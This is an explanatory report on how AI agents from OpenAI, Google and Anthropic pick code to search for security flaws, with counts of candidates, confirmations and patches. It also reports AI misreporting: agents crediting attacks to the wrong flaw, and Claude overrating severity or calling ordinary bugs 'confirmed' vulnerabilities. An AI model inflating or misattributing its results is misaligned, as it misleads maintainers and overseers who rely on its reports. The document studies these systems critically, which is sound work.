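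OpenAI has explained its choice of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, more fully than its choice of any other target. It searched the kernel in October 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that the researchers chose Linux because billions of people depend on it, because its 40 million lines of code offer many ways in, and because they wanted to learn how well a model would cope with code of that size and importance. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* calls the pipeline autonomous, which is largely fair within Linux, since the agents selected the 7% of the code that they audited.

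The run cost about $1.2 million and produced these counts:

| Stage | Count | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 2,308 | 100% |
| Reproduced in a virtual machine | 1,724 | 75% |
| Distinct flaws with a working attack | 948 | 41% |

Each of the 948 flaws lets an ordinary user of a computer take full control of it. The agents wrote 1,169 working attacks, but some exploited the same flaw. The cost was about $1,280 per flaw, or $1,038 per attack. By the end of the ten-day scan and manual analysis, Linux's maintainers had fixed 61 of the flaws in the main version of the kernel.

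In an early run, OpenAI's agents claimed 200 successful attacks, but human reviewers found that 20 had gained control through an unknown flaw other than the one they were supposed to test. A validator that checked only for full control would have passed these attacks and credited the wrong flaw. OpenAI then added an independent check for this error. Its researchers still review every attack and patch before sending anything to the maintainers.

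### How Big Sleep came to search SQLite

Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and its team of vulnerability researchers, Project Zero, built an agent called Big Sleep. In November 2024, Google announced that Big Sleep had found a memory error in a widely used program. ITPro's *Google’s Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability* reports that Google believes this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable flaw of that kind in such software.

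The program was SQLite, a small database built into phones and browsers. Project Zero said at the time that its researchers had collected recent changes to SQLite and removed the trivial ones by hand. They then asked the agent to look for related flaws those changes had left unfixed. People chose the program and supplied the starting points, much as Trail of Bits' engineers later did with old CVEs.

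In 2025, Big Sleep found another flaw in SQLite, CVE-2025-6965, after a very different lead. Google's threat-intelligence analysts, who track hacking groups, had seen signs that somebody was preparing an attack but couldn't identify the flaw behind it, according to Techzine. In effect, the attackers chose Big Sleep's target, and the analysts noticed their interest in it.

This is a strong reason to search a particular program because it rests on evidence of a coming attack rather than a guess about what attackers might want. But such evidence is available only when attackers leave traces. Google Cloud believes this was the first time anyone had used an AI agent to directly foil an attempt to exploit a flaw. Outsiders can check that the flaw existed, but not how close the attack was. The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use* repeats Google's description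 of the flaw as critical, but Techzine reports a severity score of 7.2 out of 10, which the standard scale labels "high".

Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns, similarly ran its own set of agents on stolen code while investigating the theft of a company's repositories. Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* reports that the agents found over 100 verified, high-severity flaws in two days. The theft made this code urgent to examine, since the thieves could be searching it for the same flaws.

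Google hasn't disclosed how most of Big Sleep's other targets were chosen. In early August 2025, it announced 20 flaws that the agent had found, mostly in open-source software, and it doesn't appear to have published a newer total. A Google spokesperson, quoted in Dataconomy's *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection* (2025), said that the agent had found and reproduced each flaw without human intervention, and that a human expert checked each one before Google reported it. She didn't explain in that statement how the programs were chosen.

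Google had an obvious reason to search its own browser, Chrome, and has published figures for it. Google's *Chrome stronger with every update* reports that in 2025 Big Sleep found flaws in Chrome's graphics code and in V8, the part that runs websites' JavaScript. In early 2026, the Chrome team built a separate system of agents using Google's Gemini models. Two releases, Chrome 149 and 150, then fixed 1,072 security defects, more than the previous 23 releases combined, according to SecurityWeek.

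Google attributes the surge to the Gemini system, so it shouldn't be credited to Big Sleep. Not all of the 1,072 fixed defects were serious. Google also had an advantage over outside searchers because its own engineers could write and release the fixes.

### CodeMender starts from a crash

CodeMender, which Google DeepMind announced in October 2025, mainly repairs code. It can patch a newly reported vulnerability or rewrite existing code to rule out a whole class of flaws. Google DeepMind (2025) reported contributing 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, some to projects as large as 4.5 million lines. It hasn't published the rule, if any, for choosing those projects.

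Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz in July 2026, and a fixed rule selects which OSS-Fuzz flaws the agent examines. When a fuzzer triggers a memory error in an enrolled C or C++ project, the system automatically passes the crash and the surrounding code to CodeMender. The agent investigates several possible causes in parallel, decides how to repair the flaw, drafts a patch, and tests that the program still compiles and no longer crashes.

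Projects already in OSS-Fuzz get this service without asking, but their maintainers can opt out. Kilian and Ingram say that Google also withholds patches from projects whose rules ban AI-written code. They call the review by Google's engineers a temporary measure, so Google may later send patches that no employee has read. Maintainers would still decide whether to accept them. Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed* says that developers also review and apply each patch in the commercial version.

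Kilian and Ingram don't say how many patches CodeMender has produced through OSS-Fuzz or how many of those patches maintainers have accepted. The 72 fixes from 2025 can't be used to estimate either number, because they predate CodeMender's connection to OSS-Fuzz and came from projects that Google selected another way.

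## How did Anthropic choose and scan more than a thousand open-source projects, and how many bugs were fixed?

Anthropic has published fuller counts from its search of open-source software than OpenAI or Google has from theirs. Outsiders can follow the findings from first suspicion to released fix, but they can't tell how Anthropic chose the projects, because it has published neither a list of them nor a rule for selecting them.

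In February 2026, Anthropic said it had found over 500 vulnerabilities in open-source code with the model Claude Opus 4.6. Two months later it introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which can find zero-days and write working attacks for them on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) describes a test in which the new model turned known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks in 181 of 250 trials, while Opus 4.6 succeeded twice. Anthropic ran the test itself and had removed some of the browser's defences.

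Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and launched Project Glasswing on 7 April to let defenders use the model first. About 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, got access so they could search their own software for vulnerabilities, while Anthropic searched open-source projects.

### How projects got onto the list

Anthropic's May 2026 update, *Project Glasswing*, describes the targets as more than 1,000 open-source projects that "collectively underpin much of the internet" and much of the company's own infrastructure. This gives the aim of the selection but not how Anthropic measured each project's importance. Nothing in the update suggests that a model chose the projects. The number of projects is also uncertain, because another passage puts it in the "thousands".

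OSS-Fuzz is a likely source of the projects. Anthropic regularly tests its models on roughly a thousand OSS-Fuzz repositories. A model gets one run from each of about 7,000 entry points, and Anthropic grades the worst crash from each run on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, full control of the program. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels and reached level 5 ten times. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher. If the search for real vulnerabilities started from the same repositories, Google's staff indirectly chose many of Anthropic's targets, because they decide which projects OSS-Fuzz accepts.

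Anthropic hasn't said that the two groups are the same, and its search clearly went beyond the crash test. The published findings include two flaws that wouldn't show up as crashes. One let someone become an administrator of Rocket.Chat, a workplace chat program, without logging in properly, and the other let strangers read the database of Ghost, a publishing program.

Anthropic has also committed to scanning any open-source package it adopts in future. This rule is clear, but it protects Anthropic first. It would not cover a library that hospitals depend on but Anthropic never adopts.

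Anthropic had sent reports to 281 projects by 22 May and to 680 by 2 November. Help Net Security mistakenly gives 281 as the number of projects scanned. A project without a report may contain no flaw that Claude could find, or its findings may still be waiting for review, so nobody outside Anthropic can calculate how many flaws Claude found per project scanned.

Anthropic's dashboard lists 95 published flaws (CVEs), and 37 of them (39%) are in three projects: the encryption library wolfSSL, the remote-desktop program FreeRDP and the office suite LibreOffice. These projects may have had more flaws, received more scanning, or had maintainers who published sooner. One of the wolfSSL flaws, among the most serious found in the whole search, let an attacker forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, so a fake bank site would look genuine.

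### What partners found in their own code

Anthropic's partners, which it selected, chose which code to scan. *Project Glasswing* (2026), by Cloudflare, reports that the company ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own repositories. Cloudflare's network protects millions of web applications. According to Anthropic's update, the scan found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Cloudflare's team thought the false-positive rate was lower than human testers'.

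That rate came from a long process as well as a good model. Cloudflare set up its agents to report too much, then had a separate agent try to disprove each finding. This second agent used a different prompt and couldn't add findings. Another step merged findings with the same cause. For a confirmed flaw in a shared library, further agents checked each Cloudflare program that used the library to see whether an attacker's input could reach the flaw.

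Cloudflare considers this last check the most important. It is also much easier for the code's owner to do. An outsider who finds a flaw in a public library can't inspect every private program that uses it, so they can't tell how many are at risk.

Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic says in one part of its update that its partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in about a month, but in another part it attributes that total to the partners and Anthropic together. The difference could be large, since Anthropic's own open-source search had 6,202 candidate vulnerabilities with those ratings at the time.

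In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic said that a successful attack on most partners' code could affect more than 100 million people (Aydogan, 2026, *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical global infrastructure*). The number of people at risk therefore seems to have influenced who got access, though Anthropic has not published a threshold for that either.

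Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's commercial scanner, used the weaker Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code in three weeks. Anthropic's search of open-source projects has led to 629 known patches in a year. The company attributes the slower pace largely to the extra steps in open source, where an outsider must report the flaw privately and a volunteer usually has to repair it.

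### From candidate to fix

Some of Claude's candidate findings go to one of six outside security firms, which try to reproduce each flaw, rate its severity and write a report for the maintainer. Others go straight to maintainers, for instance when they have asked for unchecked findings.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 (8.3% of candidates) | 6,376 (16.8%) |
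| Judged real | 1,726 (90.8% of those reviewed) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported after review | 467 (27.1% of those judged real) | 1,862 (31.0%) |
| Reported without review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reported | 1,596 (6.9% of candidates) | 5,087 (13.4%) |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 (90.9% of those reported) | 3,635 (71.5%) |
| Patched | 97 (6.1% of those reported) | 629 (12.4%) |

By November, five in six candidates had not been through an outside review. Of the 6,009 that passed review and were judged real, up to 4,147 had not gone to maintainers as reviewed reports. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report everything it has confirmed, although some of the 4,147 will be bugs that maintainers already knew about.

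The patched share of all candidates rose from 0.4% to 1.7%, but this is a poor measure of the findings' quality because maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't been told about. The patched share of reported findings, 12.4%, is a fairer measure. The closest figure for OpenAI's Patch the Planet is 23%, but in that project security engineers help with the checking and repairs that Anthropic more often leaves to maintainers.

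Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, estimated in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its findings at the pace it had reached by early June. The number of unreported candidate vulnerabilities grew from 21,423 in May to 32,879 in November because Anthropic added more than four candidates for every new report it sent.

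In May, Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number of patches. Many reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before publication. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic relies on Claude to notice those fixes. Many maintainers were also overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

The 90-day window explains much less now, because by late August it had passed for everything reported up to 22 May. Even if all 629 patches belonged to those first 1,596 reports, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them. Some of the 1,596 may since have turned out to be repeats, which would raise that percentage. Overload among maintainers fits the later figures better, because the share of reports they acknowledged fell from 91% to 71%.

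### Why the unreviewed findings may be worse

The firms' 94.2% approval rate may not hold for the other candidates, because the firms mostly reviewed findings that Claude had rated high or critical. As of May, 27% of all candidates had those ratings, compared with about 92% of the reviewed ones. Reviewers had looked at 28% of the candidates rated high or critical and fewer than 1% of the rest.

Help Net Security's article makes the same objection, citing an analysis by Echo, which sells software supply-chain security. Echo thought the rate might reflect only the quality of the best candidates. The article's headline goes a little too far in saying that most of the bugs "have never been checked" by a human, since the evidence covers only review by people outside Anthropic. Maintainers also read many of the reports that did not go through the firms.

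A finding rated less severe isn't necessarily less reliable. If Anthropic's two sets of May figures cover the same reviews, the firms had reviewed about 150 candidates rated medium or low and judged roughly 94% of them real. This is a tiny sample from nearly 17,000, and nobody has explained how Anthropic picked it, but it doesn't suggest that most of the rest are false.

The number of real flaws Anthropic found is still very uncertain. It would be about 35,800 if 94.2% of the unreviewed candidates were real, but about 21,800 if only half were. Anthropic could narrow this range by having the firms review a few hundred candidates drawn at random.

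The rate also includes bugs that were already known and bugs that maintainers won't fix. Anthropic counts these because it learns this only after the maintainer has replied. It concedes that the number of patches is a more reliable measure of impact.

### Counts that don't match

Besides its dashboard, Anthropic keeps a public ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report. Each entry begins as a date and a hash, which is a code computed from the finding's details. Anthropic adds the status and severity after it sends the report. It names the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure window closes, normally 90 days after the report or about 45 days after a patch. Anyone can then recompute the hash to check that the details haven't changed.

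Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that the dashboard and the ledger disagreed on how many findings had been patched. In September, the dashboard listed 421 and the ledger only 202. By November, the gap had widened, with 629 on the dashboard and 217 in the ledger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) concludes that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings in two months but only 15 fixes.

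The figure of 15 is probably much too low. On the dashboard, fixes rose by 208 over the same two months. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives Garrity's November count of the ledger as 4,866 findings reported but not fixed, plus the 217 fixed. That makes 5,083 reports, only four fewer than on the dashboard. The two records nearly match on reports but differ on fixes, most likely because the ledger shows a fix only after the disclosure window has closed. The dashboard's list of CVEs works that way, where Anthropic counts 230 but names 95.

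VulnCheck's own research also suggests that there are more fixes than the ledger lists. It traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger, although a CVE can come before a fix and some may belong to other work. Even so, outsiders can't check 412 of the 629 fixes against the ledger. Anthropic had not answered Infosecurity Magazine's request for comment on the analysis by the time the article appeared.

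VulnCheck also noticed that the number of ledger entries marked as duplicates had jumped from two to more than 1,600, and took this as evidence that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic held them back. But Anthropic defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of its own findings. It counts a finding that repeats an issue already known elsewhere as withdrawn.

In October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers. In November the dashboard listed 3,225, after Anthropic removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings. Adding back the 1,654 duplicates that VulnCheck counted gives 4,879, close to the October figure, which suggests that nearly all of the duplicates came from the unchecked reports. If so, about a third of those reports repeated another report from Anthropic. This would have little effect on the outside firms' 94.2% rate, but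 maintainers would have read many duplicate reports.

VulnCheck is right that delay has drawbacks. By September, Garrity had found 18 flaws listed in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In another case, the security company AISLE found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 CVEs, which VulnCheck presents as a reason to doubt Anthropic's warnings. The low number could also mean that the programme succeeded, since maintainers fix flaws to stop attackers from using them. Telling which explanation is right would require comparing these flaws with similar ones that other people found.

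### How severe were the flaws?

Among the ledger findings that had severity ratings from both Claude and the maintainers in September, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity suspects that Anthropic used a generic prompt to rate severity, without an expert's guidance, and criticises the company for leaving out the scores for each factor, which would let others check the ratings.

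Help Net Security's article gives the ratings for 27 early findings with CVEs. The second column combines independent scores with those from maintainers.

| Severity | Claude's rating | Later rating |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

Claude had overrated the severity of 13 of the 27 and underrated one. Temporal Server coordinates long-running tasks, and Claude rated one of its flaws critical because one customer could interfere with another's tasks. The maintainers scored the flaw 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal password. Anthropic says maintainers apply their own projects' severity rules, which Claude doesn't have when it rates a flaw.

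The outside firms seem to agree with Claude much more than the maintainers do. The firms gave the same severity rating as Claude in 88% of the 1,868 cases on Anthropic's dashboard. They confirmed 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings and lowered most of the others one step, to high.

The 88% makes the model look better than it is, however, because it covers only reviewed findings in the ledger. In May, reviewers agreed that 62.4% of the candidates Claude had rated high or critical deserved one of those two ratings. In the November comparison, the equivalent share is 96%. Claude may have become better at judging severity, but the ledger leaves out findings that Anthropic doesn't plan to report, so it probably excludes many of the worst misjudgements.

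### Five reports about curl

Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, was one of the first maintainers to publish a full account of a Mythos scan. Glasswing offered open-source projects access to Mythos through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg signed up but never got to use it himself, so someone with access ran it on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent him the report on 6 May.

The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that his team spent several hours on them and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explains, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it didn't classify as vulnerabilities, and hardly any of these were false positives.

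Stenberg concluded that the excitement over Mythos was mainly marketing. Garrity cites the result as a reason to doubt Anthropic's true-positive rate. One accepted finding out of five is far below 94.2%, but curl is an unusually hard target. Other AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex Security, had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes there in the previous eight to ten months, so Mythos could find only the bugs that remained. A fair comparison would run every tool on the same earlier version of curl.

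Stenberg acknowledged that the first tools had more and easier bugs to find, and that Mythos might do better on other code. He also thinks AI tools in general are far better than traditional code analysers at finding security flaws.

### Scanning projects that volunteer

In October, Anthropic changed how it chooses projects. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company was "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check findings. In response, it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly scans projects whose maintainers have applied and sends the maintainers the results without human review.

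Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) gives far clearer selection criteria than those for the original thousand projects. Like OSS-Fuzz, Anthropic looks for established projects that many others depend on or that handle input from untrusted sources. It also considers a project's age, how often it changes, its criticality score and its GitHub stars, among other things. New projects and copies of existing ones don't usually qualify. Anthropic decides each case separately rather than by formula. Maintainers put their projects forward and Anthropic's staff accept or reject them, so people still choose the targets rather than the model.

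Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports a trial in which professional testers checked 97 findings from an early version of the scanner, all rated high or critical, in 48 projects. They judged 85 suitable for reporting, 11 genuine but already known or repeated, and one invalid.

Curl's maintainers then joined, and on 5 November they received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) gives the team's verdicts:

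| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

(VulnCheck's less complete tally, with 34 reports and six confirmed, dates from before the team had finished.)

The scanner correctly identified a problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%) and a vulnerability in 11%. Either figure could be reported as its accuracy rate. Stenberg says the reports are high in quality but use the word "vulnerability" much too readily. His team had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so the 11% is somewhat lower than it would have been under the old standard.

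Severity probably explains much of the contrast with the trial. The trial's 97 findings were all rated high or critical, whereas Claude had rated 44 of the 45 curl findings low and the other medium. A scanner can be accurate about serious flaws in 48 projects and still produce mostly trivial findings in a program that people have searched for years. For the same reason, the firms' results, which come mostly from severe findings, can't show how good the remaining candidates are.

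Stenberg said curl might leave the service if the findings stayed this trivial. But Luna Tong of Anthropic also used OSS Scanner to find one of curl's worst flaws in a long time, CVE-2026-92392. It could let a malicious server take over a program that is uploading a file to it. Curl's team rated the flaw high rather than critical because an attack needs many conditions to be right and would most likely just cause a crash.

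It was a memory error in curl's handling of HTTP/2, a common web protocol. The Mythos report in May had covered that part of the code and found no memory errors anywhere in curl. Unless the error was added later, the first scan missed it. One scan that finds few bugs is therefore weak evidence that few remain, even in a program as thoroughly tested as curl.

The Apache Software Foundation, which looks after open-source projects such as Druid and POI, also volunteered, joining Glasswing and scanning its own projects with Mythos 5, a later model. Its *Security scanning at Foundation scale* explains that each scan started from a threat model for the project. This cost about a fifth less than scanning without one, because the agents spent less time rediscovering design decisions the project had already documented. The threat model also let maintainers exclude findings outside it. Three of the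 five findings in curl's first Mythos report were of this kind.

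## How do systems decide where to look inside a project?

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which Anthropic's staff chose the open-source projects to scan and Claude chose which files to read first. Of these decisions about where to look, people have handed over the choice of files most completely.

### Rating every file from 1 to 5

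The researchers put a program and its source code on a system with no internet connection. They ask Claude to rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that reads raw data from the internet or checks who a user is might get a 5. Agents then start on the highest-rated files and work down the list, each concentrating on a different file.

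Each agent is essentially asked to find a security vulnerability in the program. It either reports that it found nothing or writes up the bug with a working attack. Giving each agent its own file reduces repetition, since hundreds of agents with identical instructions might all find the same bug.

A final agent reads each report and judges whether the bug is "real and interesting", which filters out real flaws that would affect only one user in a million. A model therefore selects where the search starts and which results deserve attention, and the researchers' budget limits how far down the list the agents get.

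Having a model score functions from 1 to 5 may be a poor way to decide where to look. *Sift or Get Off the PoC* found that when a model scored functions one at a time, the scores were inconsistent even with a clear rubric. Its method therefore has the model compare functions with each other in many shuffled batches, then averages each function's position. But the paper's test of this method was easier than a bug hunt, because the model had a security notice describing the flaw.

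Anthropic doesn't appear to have published its findings broken down by rating. If nearly all the confirmed flaws were in files rated 5, that would be good evidence that the ratings predict where flaws are, provided the agents had also searched many files rated 2.

### What a wrong rating costs

Suppose an email program has ten files, and its developers can afford ten agent runs at $20 each. They run the agent twice on each of the five highest-rated files. Two files contain a flaw, and each run on a flawed file has a 50% chance of finding it.

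| File | What it does | Flaw? | Rating | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| messages | Reads incoming emails | Yes | 5 | 2 |
| login | Checks passwords | No | 5 | 2 |
| attachments | Unpacks attached files | No | 5 | 2 |
| network | Talks to the mail server | No | 4 | 2 |
| display | Lays out formatted emails | No | 4 | 2 |
| search | Searches old emails | No | 3 | 0 |
| contacts | Stores addresses | No | 3 | 0 |
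| fonts | Loads fonts | Yes | 2 | 0 |
| dates | Formats dates | No | 2 | 0 |
| constants | Defines fixed values | No | 1 | 0 |

The model gave "fonts" a 2 on the incorrect assumption that fonts always come from the user's own computer. An email can carry its own font, so a stranger can send the file any input.

With two runs, the agents have a 75% chance of finding the flaw in "messages" and no chance of finding the one in "fonts", so the search finds 0.75 flaws on average. One run on every file would have found one flaw on average, and a ranking with both flawed files in the top five would have found 1.5. One bad rating therefore turns a 50% gain over the unranked search into a 25% loss. The developers won't notice, because a file that nobody searched looks the same in the results as a file with nothing wrong.

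The harder the flaws are to find, the less accurate the ratings need to be. In this example, ranking beats one run per file only if it puts more than two-thirds of the flaws in the top half of the list. If each run had only a 5% chance of finding a flaw, a second run would nearly double that chance, and a ranking only slightly better than chance would beat one run per file. If agents always found a flaw on the first attempt, ranking could not help and might cause them to miss flaws, since the developers have enough runs to search every file once.

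Bommarito hedges against bad ratings when drawing from his list of Windows functions. He gives each function a priority:

priority = reachability × risk × confidence × bonus

The first three numbers come from a model's labels, while the bonus is given for facts that the model can't invent, such as a call to a routine that copies memory. His program can then draw functions at random, favoring those with high priorities, instead of always taking the top of the list. A file like "fonts" would then have a small chance of being chosen.

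He also looked through the top of the ranking and found two recurring mistakes. The model sometimes reported a specific memory flaw in a function that never copies or writes memory, a mistake that a simple rule could often catch. It also labelled some functions as open to attack from the internet when they were more than 40 calls away from any entry point.

### Why the $50 bug cost more than $50

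Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. The worst flaw it found was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, a figure that Carlini and colleagues say "only makes sense with full hindsight".

Nobody could have known beforehand which run would find the flaw. An average run costs about $20, so $50 buys two. If one run in a thousand finds the flaw, two runs have a 0.2% chance of finding it. The $50 is what it costs to repeat the search once someone knows where to look, while the cost of discovery includes all the runs that looked elsewhere.

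Charging the whole $20,000 to one flaw, however, overstates its cost, because the search also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40, each cost about $500, not counting the people who checked them or any searches of other projects that found nothing. The same method cost roughly $10,000 for several hundred runs on FFmpeg, which decodes video for nearly every major service that handles it.

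Agents also devote much of their work to exploring the code, even when they are told where to start. Lu and Chen (2026), in *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, examined 200 runs by four agents, each given a named harness as a starting point. Finding and understanding the relevant code used 43.1% of the tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. Working out what might be wrong and how to trigger it used another 17.3%.

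The software around the model made a large difference to the cost. Three of the agents used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. One of them, OpenCode, made the program crash in all ten of its unaided tasks at $0.86 per task, while another, Cybench, succeeded in five at $4.93 per task. Cybench cuts off older parts of its history, which may force it to reread the same code.

### How the DARPA finalists ranked suspicious code

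Several finalists in DARPA's contest ranked suspected flaws instead of files. Zhang and colleagues describe three ways of doing it.

Shellphish and Lacrosse used weighted votes. Several conventional tools and language models each scored a piece of code, and the system combined the scores, giving some more weight than others. Suppose a conventional analyser's vote counts for one point and each of two models' votes counts for two. A function that the analyser and one model both flag gets three points, so the system examines it before a function that only one model flags. Voting works best when the tools and models make different errors, because two models that are wrong about the same function would outvote an analyser that is right.

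Theori used a language model's token probabilities as confidence scores. Before writing each token, a language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. If the model is asked whether a function contains a flaw and gives "yes" a probability of 90%, the system can record 0.9 as the confidence score. The model doesn't have to write an explanation, which saves a lot of money when there is a long list of warnings to check. However, the score only measures how strongly the model leans towards an answer, and the answer can be wrong even when the score is high.

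Some teams also gave their systems lists of risky functions, known as sinks. One example in Java is a function that runs system commands, which is dangerous if an outsider can influence the command. The system looks for places where the program calls a listed function and tries to reach them with its own input. The lists turn human experience into a fixed rule, and they suit Java because many Java flaws come from unsafe use of such functions. They don't help with flaws that involve no listed function.

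Trail of Bits' agent decided what to attack while writing inputs, rather than working from a separate list of suspicious code. The team still came second, so explicit ranking wasn't essential to placing well. Zhang and colleagues couldn't measure how much each method contributed because the systems combined many techniques and the submitted logs were incomplete.

Models can also direct a fuzzer to particular parts of the code. Fuzzers normally favour inputs that reach new code and spend less time on code they have already covered. When Bajaj and colleagues searched Linux, an agent chose a group of related functions in the code that combines several network connections into one, and had the fuzzer concentrate on them. The fuzzer then triggered a flaw that more than four years of testing had missed. The flaw occurs only if someone adds a connection while the system is sending data, so covering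 each piece of code separately would never reveal it.

### Why searches favour memory errors

All these methods work best when a test that takes little effort to run can tell real flaws from imagined ones. For memory errors, that test is usually AddressSanitizer, a tool built into common compilers that adds checks around a program's memory operations during compilation. If an input makes the program read or write outside the memory it should be using, the checks stop the program and print a report. An agent that reports such a flaw only has to supply the input that triggers it.

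According to Carlini and colleagues, AddressSanitizer perfectly separates real bugs from invented ones. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that an earlier model had found, and all 112 were real.

They give three other reasons for concentrating on memory errors. The first is that operating systems and browsers are written in C and C++, which allow these errors. They consider this reason the most important, and it is the only one that concerns the danger to users. The other two are that people have already found the easy bugs in such programs, which makes the rest a good test of a model, and that their own team knows this kind of flaw well.

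A confirmed memory error may still do little damage. FFmpeg divides each video frame into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. In that table, 65,535 means "no slice". An attacker can make a frame with so many slices that a real one gets that number. The program then mistakes empty space beside the picture for part of that slice and writes outside its memory. Fuzzers and human reviewers missed the bug for 16 years. But it lets an attacker write only a few bytes, and Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily turn it into a working attack. AddressSanitizer detects memory errors but doesn't assess how much harm they could do, so the last agent checks whether a bug is interesting.

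How easily a flaw can be confirmed also affects where systems look. A team with AddressSanitizer and few human reviewers has good reason to send its agents to code that decodes files and network data, and away from authorization code, where they would find business-logic flaws that a simple script can't confirm.

Libvirt, which manages virtual machines, had a flaw of this kind. *Antaeus* (Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues, 2026) describes a libvirt function that sets how long the program waits for a reply. The function lacked a one-line check to turn away users who may only view settings, so such a user could set the wait to zero and disrupt the service. Every line in the function is correct, and the missing check causes no memory error. The flaw is visible only when the function is compared with similar ones that have the check.

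A system can miss as much by limiting the types of flaw it looks for as by limiting the files it searches. *RealVuln* (2026), a comparison of code scanners, includes an agent that picks three to five categories of threat for each project and ignores the rest. The paper reports that about 60% of the agent's findings were correct, but that the agent missed whole classes of vulnerability by design.

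### How much do agents need to be told?

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 1,507 known memory flaws from OSS-Fuzz projects, with four levels of guidance. At level 0, the agent gets only the code. Level 1 adds a short description of the flaw, level 2 adds the chain of function calls that leads to the crash, and level 3 adds the fix.

An agent using GPT-4.1 triggered 3.5% of the flaws at level 0 and 9.4% at level 1. The description added at level 1, which had a median length of 24 words and usually gave the flaw's type and rough location, made the agent almost three times as successful. The level 0 figure slightly understates the agent's success, because it got no credit for finding a different flaw in the same program.

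Wang and colleagues then ran agents at level 0 on current versions of 431 OSS-Fuzz projects, which contained 1,748 programs to attack. People had chosen the projects, but nobody told the agents where in the code to look.

| Model | Crashes | Zero-days confirmed by hand | Programs per zero-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 16 | 7 | 250 |
| GPT-5 | 56 | 22 | 79 |

The two models found 25 distinct zero-days between them, including four that both found. The small overlap suggests that different models look in different places, and that a second model can be worth running even if it is weaker.

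Agents also found new flaws while looking for known ones. During the benchmark tests, some of their inputs still crashed programs after the developers had fixed the known flaw. Wang and colleagues traced these crashes to nine more zero-days, which had been in the code for at least 969 days on average.

*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives agents much more help. Its 344 tasks involve known flaws in the Linux kernel and in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox. The instructions name the source files or folders to examine, the type of vulnerability and the kind of error it should cause, but not its exact location or cause. They also forbid fuzzing. GPT-5.5 solved 58% of the tasks within the 90-minute limit, including 77% of those in Linux.

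That 58% measures how well an agent finishes a search that people have narrowed, so it isn't comparable with the one zero-day per 79 programs in the open-ended runs. The model was also newer, and every task contained a flaw that somebody had already found, whereas many of the 1,748 programs may have had nothing to find.

The benchmark also shows that a crash doesn't prove a system found the intended flaw. GPT-5.5 produced crashes in 58 of the Chrome tasks, but the intended flaw caused the crash in only 49 of them. This matters less in a real search, where an unexpected flaw is just as useful.

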